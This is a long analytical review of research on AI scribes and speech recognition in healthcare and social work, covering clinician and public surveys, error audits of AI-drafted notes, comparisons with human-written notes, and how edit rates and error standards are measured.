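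Ten of the fourteen preferred the scribe to writing notes themselves. Since only six trusted it, at least four preferred it without trusting its accuracy. This is sensible if they see the draft as a starting point. One physician said the scribe did a great job but that "you still need to review notes", while another found that it produced a "lousy history" for most patients and took a lot of time to edit. Professionals may keep using a scribe whose drafts they don't trust, so a high adoption rate doesn't show that they trust it.

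*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger British survey that included questions about errors and corrections. In August 2025, the team surveyed 1,003 GPs through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network. Of the 2,855 doctors they emailed, 21% completed the survey. The other 402 respondents came through an advertisement on the site's homepage, and the team could not calculate a response rate for them. The results on errors come from only the 141 GPs who used AI scribes.

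Among these users, 44% found errors in between 10% and 30% of their notes. At that rate, a GP who used the scribe for 26 patients a day would find three to eight faulty notes. Most errors were not serious, but 14% of users judged that the errors had significant or critical implications. Frequent small errors might keep a doctor alert, but they might also lead her to assume that the scribe's errors are trivial and so miss a serious one, such as an omitted symptom.

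About 41% of the doctors said they corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Those who corrected few notes may have simpler consultations or may leave harmless mistakes alone, so a low correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. As in the interviews, the doctors could report only the errors they had noticed, and correcting a note doesn't prove that a doctor checked it thoroughly.

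Fifty-five percent of the users rated the notes as "better than standard medical documentation, requiring minimal revision". That answer combines opinions about quality and editing, and a GP might hold only one of them. It also isn't comparable with the 42.9% of emergency physicians who trusted their scribe, because a doctor can think a note is better than her own and still not trust it to be accurate. Half of the GPs were slightly concerned about the medicolegal risks.

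#### Who drops out of the figures

Estimates of how many GPs use AI scribes differ widely, which matters because current users are the people who answer questions about trust. Blease and colleagues put the share at 14%. In Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 57% of the 597 GPs who used AI used it for notes and documentation, or about 16% of all 2,108 respondents. In a Queen Mary University of London survey described by Barts Charity (2026), 40% of 598 GPs were using AI scribes. Use may have grown between the surveys, but a survey about scribes may also attract GPs who already use them.

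Another 23% of the GPs in the Queen Mary survey had used a scribe in the past. According to *AI scribes spread rapidly across UK primary care*, past users most often stopped because of a lack of support from their practice or medicolegal and liability issues. If the doctors who worry most about liability stop using scribes, a survey of current users will understate the profession's concern. The emergency physicians were all volunteers, so the 42.9% may be higher than it would be among colleagues who never applied for a licence.

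### Whom patients and clinicians hold accountable

For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients in New York who had been to appointments where a doctor used an AI scribe. Unlike the Turing Institute's researchers, they asked whom people would hold accountable.

| Whom patients held responsible | Medical errors linked to the scribe | Security breaches |
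|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 64.1% | 5.8% |
| Vendors | 24.3% | 76.7% |
| Hospitals | 10.7% | 16.5% |

Patients seem to have assigned responsibility to whoever could have prevented the problem, and they didn't blame doctors for everything. A doctor can correct a note but has no control over a vendor's servers. Calabresi and the American Medical Association start from roughly the same principle, although the patients, one of whom wrote "It's all on the doctor," apparently expected the doctor to catch the scribe's mistakes.

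The team also interviewed 18 of the 34 clinicians it had approached. The clinicians accepted that they had the final say over the note, but were more likely than patients to see responsibility as shared with hospitals and vendors. The method may explain part of this difference. The patients' answers add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that each patient picked one party, whereas clinicians could name all three in an interview. The patients were also young and well educated on average, with four in five holding a degree, and were recruited through a commercial app, so we can't infer from the results what a typical patient thinks, let alone a parent in a child protection case.

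### Which differences between users the surveys measured

Researchers have mostly asked professionals about their experience, specialty, frequency of use and training without comparing the answers with how much respondents trust and check the drafts. That comparison could explain why one professional checks more carefully than another.

| Difference between users | What researchers recorded | What they did not compare |
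|---|---|---|
| Experience | Marquis and colleagues recorded years in practice, from under five to over twenty | Trust in the scribe among newer and older physicians |
| Specialty | The same team surveyed eight general and six paediatric emergency physicians | Trust in the two groups |
| Frequency of use | Bright and colleagues found that almost 60% of generative AI users used it daily or weekly | Trust among frequent and occasional users |
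| Training | All the emergency physicians had attended an hour of compulsory training | Trained and untrained users |

Dividing the fourteen physicians' answers by experience would have been pointless, because some groups would have contained only two or three people. Bright and colleagues compared professions and found that over 60% of generative AI users trusted its outputs in every professional group except university staff. But that result concerns generative AI in general, not transcription specifically, and some of the groups were small.

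Blease and colleagues had enough GPs to test whether scribe use varied by age, role and practice size, but they did not test whether the way GPs checked the notes varied too. GPs aged 56 or over, locums and those in the smallest practices were less likely to use a scribe. The Royal College of General Practitioners likewise found that 33% of male GPs used AI compared with 25% of female GPs, and that use was lower in deprived areas, but these differences in use do not show which GPs review drafts well.

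The GP survey supports one explanation for why trust differs, that users have different kinds of conversations. Users said the scribes made more errors when several people were in the room (38%), when patients had complex histories (35%) and when the patient's main language wasn't English (31%). A GP whose patients mostly come alone with a sore throat may have good reason to trust her scribe more than a colleague does. These findings also fit what social workers told interviewers about large families and accents.

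Training is the most obvious gap, since it's the difference employers can change most easily. In another survey of UK GPs, 95% reported no professional training in generative AI (Uppsala University, *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice*, 2025). That makes it hard to find enough trained users to compare with untrained ones.

Even if researchers compared how often people use a tool with how much they trust it, the results would be hard to interpret. People may come to trust a tool by using it, or use it often because they already trust it. Esnaashari and colleagues' finding that optimism was about twice as common among AI users as among non-users is ambiguous in the same way. In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, one physician's trust grew with use. Another assumed that the scribe was accurate in languages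 the physician couldn't speak, which using it could not have confirmed. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate these effects.

### How a promised check affects the public's view

The public can't watch a social worker review a draft, so their confidence depends on what they're told about the review. Meers and colleagues tested how much difference being told makes. They recruited carers in England through Prolific and, after excluding 25 who failed an attention check, had a sample of 1,102. About half cared for someone who had been through a social care needs assessment, and 10% had had one themselves. The sample isn't representative of the public, but these carers are more likely than most people to know what an assessment involves.

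Everyone read about Alex, who has mobility problems and asks the council for support. A social worker visits Alex at home and asks questions for about an hour, during which Alex becomes tearful. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three endings:

- the social worker types notes on a laptop during the conversation and reviews them afterwards (358 people);
- software records the conversation and drafts a summary, which the social worker reviews and corrects where necessary (378 people);
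- software does the same, but the social worker downloads the summary without checking it against the recording (366 people).

In all three versions, the social worker then uses the notes or summary to decide what Alex needs. Participants rated the process on nine aspects of fairness, using a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, differences in the average ratings very likely come from the text.

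| Did the process... | Manual notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| let Alex express themselves? | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| provide enough information for a fair decision? | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| respect Alex's privacy? | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| treat Alex as a person? | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| aim to understand Alex's situation fully? | 3.87 | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| give Alex enough control? | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
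| collect only the minimum information? | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |
| seem transparent? | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| seem impartial? | 3.94 | 3.79 | 3.21 |

The unchecked summary scored significantly lower than the checked one on eight of the nine measures, and five of its averages fell below the neutral point. The exception was data collection, which makes sense because the software records the same conversation whether or not anybody reviews the summary.

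The checked summary did about as well as manual notes on six measures. (The article's text gives the number as five but lists six, and the statistical tests match the list.) It did worse on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only the minimum information. Checking can do little about privacy or the amount of information collected, since the objection is to the recording itself.

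The checked AI summary's apparent gains over manual notes are tiny. More people agreed that it gave enough information and that the process was transparent, and Meers told the CELCIS webinar that these increases were statistically significant. But the published tests of the average ratings show no significant difference on either measure. It is safer to conclude only that the checked AI summary seemed no less transparent than manual notes.

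Some of the ratings fell for reasons unrelated to the summary's accuracy. The rating for self-expression dropped from 4.08 to 3.72, even though Alex had the same chance to speak in both AI versions, because the conversation ended before any checking could take place. Meers suggested in his talk that how a council uses a tool can affect how people see all their dealings with the council, and this result is a good example.

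The social worker reviewed the record in both the manual version and the checked one, so she is careless only in the unchecked one. People may have objected to her carelessness as much as to unchecked AI. A fourth version, with manual notes that nobody reread, would have helped to separate the two. No participant read a version that didn't mention checking. In the webinar, Meers described the unchecked version as containing no reference to a check, but the text that participants read states that the social worker didn't make one. We therefore don't know what families assume when nobody tells them whether a record was checked.

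The experiment shows that a couple of sentences promising a check can make the process seem fairer, but it doesn't test whether the check finds errors. Participants never saw a summary, and the social worker in the story had no real errors to catch. Participants also weren't told how long she spent, so they could imagine a two-minute skim or a line-by-line comparison. A council that told families "a social worker checks every summary" might win much the same approval whether its reviewers caught 95% of errors or half of them. The result fits Green's warning that promises of human oversight can make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt.

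#### Four attitudes to AI note-taking

After the ratings, participants wrote nearly 46,000 words of comments, which the researchers sorted into four attitudes.

*Enthusiasts* thought the tools would save time, let social workers pay attention to the person, and record details they might forget. Some believed that AI has "no bias", which is more than the evidence supports. Even the enthusiasts didn't want to remove the human check.

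*Cautious adopters* were content with the technology as long as a human made the decision, and the individual gave clear consent and had a chance to see and correct the summary.

*Pragmatists* disliked the idea but thought it inevitable, given how stretched social care is. One hoped that "blunders in dealing with humans" would disappear over time.

*Resistant* participants mostly objected to AI in social care rather than to AI in general. They doubted that it could pick up tone, distress or body language. One asked what would happen if a person changed their mind halfway through, which is a fair question because a language model may keep the first answer.

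Meers told the webinar that most people who commented were cautious adopters, and that a minority, who tended to be older, were resistant. But before asking for comments, the team had explained the study and given participants a link to the Magic Notes website. Some may have commented more favourably after reading the supplier's own description.

The conditions that cautious adopters set are harder to meet than they seem. Lawrence and colleagues found that 81.6% of their New York patients consented to the use of an AI scribe after a brief description, but only 55.3% did after a longer one that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. A council that explains its tool properly should therefore expect more people to refuse than if it gave a one-line explanation.

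Letting people correct their own summaries could improve accuracy more. Alex was in the room and might notice a missing remark that the social worker had forgotten. But Alex might want to remove something true but unwelcome, so the social worker would still have to decide what stayed in. None of the three endings gave Alex a copy, so the experiment can't show whether carers would think giving one was fairer than a check by the social worker alone.

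## What audits find in AI transcripts and notes

An auditor compares a draft with the recording or transcript of the conversation, and can therefore count errors that users in interviews and surveys never noticed. Most audits examine unreviewed drafts, so they measure how many errors a reviewer has to find, but not how many she catches.

### A census of three AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes and counted the errors in the notes. No real patients took part. British doctors talked to actors in 57 of the consultations, and 45 were simulated American appointments. The team wrote the other 40 and deliberately included details that scribes tend to get wrong in 30 of them. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

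The team calls its audit a census because it searched every note, in three steps:

1. An AI model compared each note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven of these passes looked for a particular kind of error and the twelfth for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model dropped the candidates it rated unimportant, leaving 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies tried to refute each remaining candidate, and a third settled their disagreements. Only 618 candidates survived.

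The 618 errors were found in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. This percentage is more informative than the error count, which includes duplicates because several passes sometimes found the same error. The team estimates that there were about 265 distinct errors.

The planted details didn't inflate the share of notes with errors. Of the notes on those consultations, 18.3% contained a verified error, compared with 43.4% of the notes on the British recordings. Without the 40 consultations the team wrote, the overall share would have been 36.8%.

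The share also varied by product, from 21.3% to 42.3%, but these figures don't rank the products fairly because the inputs differed. The scribe with the lowest share received written transcripts, while the other two processed audio and could make speech recognition errors.

### Where the errors cluster

The five largest groups account for more than half of the 618 findings.

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimated) | Example |
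|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | A patient takes ibuprofen for cramps, but the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice that follows from it |
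| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
| Invented examinations | 42 | 13 | The note on a telephone consultation has a physical examination section describing a rash |

Some of these errors may be rarer in practice. The scribes in the study had no access to patient records, whereas a scribe connected to a hospital's system could look up a patient's name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes would still contain a verified error.

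The invented names also show that the scribes filled gaps with plausible content, a problem that patient records won't fix. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies is inaudible, but the note records an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Another 46 findings involved plans or options that the notes recorded as completed actions. One note described a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. A similar error in social work would be a draft that records "I'll ring the school" as a call already made. The social worker would probably remember that she hadn't rung, but a colleague who took over the case would have no reason to doubt the record.

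The scribes also made errors when speakers corrected themselves. A doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed this to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded the thumb splint as fitted. All the examples come from that single consultation, so they show that such errors can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

### What the clinicians' blind checks found

AI models did nearly all of the counting, so the census's reliability depends on whether doctors would agree with the models. Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had confirmed.

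| Clinician | Upheld by the models: judged real errors | Rejected by the models: judged real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Physician author of the study | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The second column suggests that few of the 618 are false alarms. The third indicates that the models also discarded real errors, which would make 31.3% an underestimate. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could also happen if clinicians tend to agree with whatever is flagged for them. Including a few deliberately false items would have helped to test for this.

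The physician author, Sebastian Fox, also designed the study. Fox's team works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI and so benefits if buyers believe that scribes need careful evaluation. However, the team used none of its own commercial products in the census, and it published every finding along with the instructions it gave the models. Outsiders can rerun the method, but they can't check the figures for each product because the team withheld the product names and the notes.

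### How the counting standard changes the error rate

The team then tested how much the result depended on the instructions. It had a model review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again under a different standard. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before sign-off, even if it was minor or arguable. The team calls the new instruction lenient because it lets more candidates count as errors, though it holds the scribes to a stricter standard.

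| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates counted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same model and evidence, changing the instruction raised the share of candidates counted as errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review kept every error the panel had accepted and added 889 more. The difference was largest for text under the wrong heading, where the share rose from 4.3% in the panel's review to 88.5% in the lenient one.

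The two instructions define an error differently, so neither figure is the true error rate. The strict standard is better for estimating how often a note contains a clear and important mistake, and the lenient one for estimating how much tidying a careful user will want to do.

#### Why users may disagree about similar drafts

Two colleagues could read the same 20 drafts, agree about every sentence, and still give opposite answers about whether the tool is accurate. One might count only clear mistakes that matter, while the other counts everything she would change before signing. If their counts differed as much as those under the two instructions did, the first would find errors in about six drafts and the second in 19.

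This could explain some of the disagreement among social workers. The interviewee who looked for glaring errors and the one who rewrote her tool's cold language were applying different standards. The same problem affects the survey in which GPs reported how many of their notes contained errors, because each GP decided what counted as an error.

However, the census measured AI reviewers, and nobody knows whether professionals' standards differ as widely. A service could find out fairly easily by asking several staff to mark up the same ten drafts. If they mark the same sentences but disagree about which ones matter, they have different standards. If one of them misses a false statement that the others found, the problem is her checking, and a stricter definition won't fix it.

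#### What to ask a vendor about its error rate

The standard also affects comparisons between products. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates counted as errors was about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two weaker products swapped ranks.

Fox and colleagues note that NHS England requires organisations to obtain a supplier's error rate before adopting a scribe, but doesn't set a standard for measuring it. Buyers may therefore be unable to compare suppliers' error rates, even when suppliers report them honestly.

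The unit matters as well. Topaz and colleagues mention studies that report fabrication rates of around 1% to 3%, and warn that researchers define fabrication differently. In one study with ties to a vendor, which the census cites, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. If a note has 20 sentences and fabrications fall at random, the chance that it contains at least one is:

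1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

Fabrications probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of notes affected. But the same tool could have fabrications in 1.5% of its sentences and in a quarter of its notes, and a buyer would react very differently to those two figures.

### Why most audits find mainly omissions

Omissions are the most common type of error in most audits. They made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, and 76.3% of errors across five products in a study by Anderson and colleagues. In another study cited in the census, they accounted for 86.3% of the errors in notes ChatGPT wrote from transcripts. All six Canadian scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* produced notes rated good to excellent, but none was consistently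 free of errors, and omissions were among the common ones.

Omissions were only 23.1% of the verified errors in the census, but this share may understate how often the three scribes left things out. Omissions are more often a matter of judgement than fabrications are, and the strict instruction resolved most doubts in the scribe's favour. The panel accepted 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications and 6.1% of the 1,284 from the search for omissions. At the 24.6% rate, the search for omissions would have produced about 316 verified errors instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest category.

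The panel also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. This was the reason for ten of the 40 rejected omissions that the team re-examined. The soundness of this reason depends on how people read the record. A doctor who looks only at the allergy section may miss a penicillin allergy recorded in the fourth paragraph.

The census's results are much closer to those of other research when it counts notes with errors instead of individual errors. It found an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in a UC Davis pilot in which doctors assessed their own notes. The methods were very different, so the similarity may be partly coincidental.

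Omissions can make up a large share of a tool's errors even when there are few of them. A tool that makes nine omissions and one fabrication in 100 notes has a higher omission share than a tool that makes 50 of each, but it is far safer. Severity also matters, and Anderson's team found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner.

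The studies of home care nurses and handwritten discharge notes found many gaps in records written without AI, too. But those gaps may differ from the ones in AI records, since a social worker writing her own notes would probably include a bruise she saw but didn't mention aloud. Fox's team cites a simulation in which adding video removed almost all the omissions from medication histories, which suggests that some omissions occur because an audio recording doesn't show things like a packet of pills.

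### How AI notes compare with notes that people write

The census can't show whether AI notes are worse than human ones, because no clinicians wrote notes on the 142 consultations. Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared the two for the US Veterans Health Administration, using 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. The human note-takers were physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, who worked from the same audio recordings as the scribes, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

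The recordings covered five simulated appointments. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from software, scored the notes on ten aspects of quality, for a maximum total of 50 points. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives the average scores for the three cases with statistically significant differences.

| Appointment | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
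| Chest pain, with doctor and patient in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure follow-up with a nurse | 38.4 | 32.8 |

People also scored higher in the other two cases, which featured speakers with accents, but those differences weren't significant. Only three clinicians wrote notes for each case, according to Melillo (2026), who covered Reddy's conference talk. The study could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that the AI scribes coped well with accents.

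The AI scribes scored lower on all ten aspects. On a five-point scale, the largest gaps were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness, according to HealthDay (2026). The gap in thoroughness fits the audits in which omissions are the most common error.

The study has several limits. Its averages combine 11 products, and vendor contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting results for individual products, so the best scribe may have done much better than the average. The clinicians wrote their notes for a study rather than between patients. Nobody edited the AI notes, so the study compared finished human notes with AI drafts.

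The rating scale is also unreliable. In an earlier study cited in the census, two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This disagreement makes small differences hard to interpret, but it's unlikely to have produced a 23.5-point gap when the raters didn't know who had written each note.

A smaller comparison favoured AI. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* scored 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient service on a similar scale. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 out of 5 against 4.67), but the AI notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94).

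The two studies differ mainly in their AI scores. Clinicians earned about 87% of the available points in the outpatient service and 77% to 88% in Reddy's three cases, while AI earned 93% in the outpatient service and 41% to 70% in Reddy's cases. Reddy's recordings were deliberately difficult and the AI average included weak products, which may explain much of the difference. A service with quiet rooms and a well-chosen AI scribe might get results closer to the outpatient trial's.

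Other comparisons are mixed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children, possibly because a parent often speaks for a child and the software has to work out whose symptoms are being described. In a vendor's evaluation cited in the census, raters found fabrications in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes for the same appointments. The raters probably defined fabrication broadly, since doctors are unlikely to have invented something in a fifth of their notes.

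Human scribes have been studied less than their long history might suggest. Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues (2017) set out to test scribes' notes in *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment*, and observed that little had been published on how to train or assess scribes. An organisation that replaces human scribes with software may therefore not know how accurate the scribes' notes were.

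### When an interpreter makes the mistake

Some errors enter the conversation before the software processes it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) used five scripted medical conversations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver. The researchers wrote 20 deliberate errors into the interpreter's lines, had medical students act out the scripts, and played the recordings to two AI scribes.

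| Whose words the interpreter got wrong | Errors passed on by scribe A | Errors passed on by scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or caregiver | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clinician | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

In one script, the patient says he doesn't hear well and sometimes has ringing in one ear. The interpreter passes on only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which turned the interpreter's omission into a false statement.

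The software isn't to blame for all of this. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would also have written down what the interpreter told her, and the study had no doctor-written notes for comparison. The scribe with explicit support for Spanish sometimes did better than such a doctor could. For example, when the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, that scribe recorded it, apparently from the caregiver's original words.

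Review is weak protection here because the doctor heard the same mistake. A note saying that a child has a night-time cough and no fever matches what she remembers. If the scribe has picked up the wheezing from the Spanish, she may even delete it, thinking it was made up.

The lower figures for the clinician's words do not measure whether the patient received the right advice. In one script, the doctor recommends Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter tells the patient every four. Both scribes recorded six hours, so the researchers counted the error as not passed on. The note accurately records what the doctor said, but the patient may take too much, and anyone who later reads the note will think the patient was told six hours.

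Similarly, the doctor asks about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asks only about the blood. In both notes, the patient denies having black stools, although the patient never heard the question. A doctor writing by hand would probably have made the same mistake, because she had asked about both.

The percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 scripted errors. They also depend on how the researchers classified unsupported denials, like the one about black stools. Under a different rule, the totals fall to 45% and 55%. The researchers tested the scribes in August 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

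### Errors in speech recognition alone

Harrington and colleagues studied only the first stage, speech recognition, in their November 2026 analysis of speech from the thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Recording conditions were excellent, with each man wearing his own microphone in a quiet room. The researchers also cut the recordings so that each five-minute sample contained one voice. The system still made 1,341 errors, which affected about 10% of the transcripts. Substitutions made up 59% of the errors, deletions 37% and insertions 4%.

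Skilled human transcription can be much more accurate than speech recognition. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* cites an evaluation of medical dictation that found a word error rate of about 7.4% for speech recognition and 0.4% for professional transcription. But people take four to ten times the length of a recording to transcribe it, so few services could afford a typist for every visit. The more realistic alternative to AI transcription is a social worker's own notes, which don't attempt to capture every word.

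The 10% also leaves out some of the most doubtful text, the 69 passages that the researchers couldn't make out. A careful typist would have marked these "inaudible", warning readers not to rely on them, but the software's guesses at 57 of them look like any other sentence.

#### Why these errors are hard to spot

About half of the substitutions made no sense in context. For example, the Sikh script Gurmukhi became "good monkey". A reviewer should notice these errors but may not be able to tell what the speaker said.

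The dangerous ones are the 26.5% that read and sound right but change the meaning, about 210 substitutions in 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three a minute. Many would do no harm, such as "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that". But 17 substitutions swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, such as "both of us" becoming "both of you". That swap would change a mother's account of who was in the house when her son got hurt.

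Such an error doesn't stand out in the text, and having read the transcript may keep the reviewer from hearing the error on the recording. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives an example in which "upper right canine" became "upper left canine". Only someone who knew which tooth the dentist meant would notice, and the mistake could lead a dentist to treat the wrong tooth.

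The system was also inconsistent. It transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, "Leicester" eight out of 13 and "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, one out of three. A reviewer who sees a name spelled correctly early in a transcript can't assume it will be right later.

#### Accents and differences between speakers

All thirteen men had non-standard British accents, so this study alone can't show that the system does better with standard ones. Harrington's earlier research, from 2023, compared the two and found worse results for West Yorkshire speakers than for speakers of standard southern English. Most errors for the Yorkshire speakers were substitutions, while most for the southern speakers were deletions, so a reviewer may need to look for wrong words in one transcript and missing words in another.

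Apart from accent, speakers differ greatly in how often they hesitate, repeat themselves or break off, and about 30% of the deletions in the new study happened at those points. A companion paper by two of the researchers, *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), examines the same recordings speaker by speaker. Of the 13 men, four had Anglo backgrounds, two from Bradford and two from Leicester, and the other nine came from Punjabi backgrounds in the two cities. With groups this small, it's hard to separate the effect of an accent from one man's way of talking.

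These differences could give two users of the same tool quite different experiences. Suppose the software gets 4% of words wrong for some families and 16% for others. Suppose also that one social worker spends 80% of her recorded time with the first group, and a colleague spends 80% with the second.

| | Time with families at 4% | Time with families at 16% | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
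| First social worker | 80% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Second social worker | 20% | 80% | 13.6% |

The second sees more than twice as many errors, even though both use the same product and apply the same standard. If the vendor advertises an average of 10%, the first will think that figure too high and the second will think the vendor dishonest. According to Healthcare Dive, an AI scribe would write a different note each time it processed the same visit, so chance adds to the difference.

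In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, several doctors linked errors to accents or unclear audio, and others described problems when relatives or staff were in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own.

Harrington and colleagues tested an open-source system, and its developers have since released a new version. Commercial tools may use better systems. But even the leading systems get 5% to 12% of words wrong in tests on spontaneous speech, as the researchers note, so a 10% error rate is not unusual.

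Uneven error rates are also unfair to the people in the records, because the families whose speech the software transcribes least accurately are likely to have the least accurate files. Replacing AI with handwritten notes wouldn't make records fair, though. *Beyond Time Saved* cites studies of manual documentation in which patients from minority backgrounds were more likely to be described in stigmatising terms. It also notes that most evaluations of scribes have involved English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. A council that serves many Punjabi-speaking families would learn more from auditing 50 of its own transcripts, grouped by language and accent, than from a vendor's overall average.

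## What editing and time records show about checking

Researchers can study what a reviewer does about a draft's errors by comparing the draft with the note she signed and looking up how long she spent on it. An audit of the unreviewed draft can't show this. Software records the edits and the time automatically, so neither depends on what a busy reviewer remembers or is willing to admit.

### The UC Davis pilot

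In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try an AI scribe and used it to draft 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers how they rated the drafts and how much they edited them.

The team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts. Most rated fewer, and the total came to 356. The physicians looked for four kinds of error and scored each from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm), assuming nobody corrected it.

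| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real statement included by accident or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Fabrications were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to be dangerous (22% versus 11%), although the numbers are small enough that this difference could be due to chance. Errors that scored 4 included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. One error that scored 5 was the omission of a CT scan the physician had discussed.

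The physicians rated drafts of their own notes, typically about four hours after the visit, and the team did not compare the drafts with recordings. Physicians would not have reported a missing detail that they had also forgotten, so the true error rates may be higher. The pilot also can't show what share of errors physicians catch, because the physicians who were supposed to catch the errors also counted them.

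Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual drafts. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median draft and left 143 drafts (14.9%) unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, or from about 6 to about 208 words in a 300-word note.

### How the edit rate is calculated

It is tempting to read the physician at 1.9% as careless and the one at 69.3% as thorough. The formula shows why that would be a mistake:

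edit rate = 100 × (words added + words substituted + words deleted) / words in the final note

This is the formula for word error rate, with the physician's signed note in place of the correct transcript. Like word error rate, it gives every word equal weight, and it also treats the signed note as correct. The examples below all start from a 200-word draft.

| What the physician does | Calculation | Edit rate |
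|---|---|---|
| Inserts a missing "not" | 1/201 | 0.5% |
| Adds 50 words about her examination and keeps everything else | 50/250 | 20% |
| Cuts 80 words of small talk | 80/120 | 67% |
| Compares the draft with the transcript and finds nothing wrong | 0/200 | 0% |
| Signs without reading | 0/200 | 0% |

In the table, the most careful physician has the same edit rate as the one who read nothing, and the physician who corrected a potentially dangerous error has a barely higher rate. The UC Davis article describes its figure as the percentage of AI-generated words changed, but a physician who adds 50 words without changing any of the AI-generated ones still has an edit rate of 20%. The median of 9.0% therefore doesn't measure how much of a typical draft was wrong.

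### Why heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking

Much of the editing at UC Davis was probably not error correction. Physicians gave 68% of the rated drafts a perfect score but left 14.9% of drafts untouched. If the two samples are alike, they edited at least 53% of all drafts despite seeing no error worth scoring. Ear, nose and throat specialists had the highest median edit rate of any specialty, 34.4%, yet at least three-quarters of the drafts they rated got a perfect score. Only three of these specialists took part, so their habits may not be typical.

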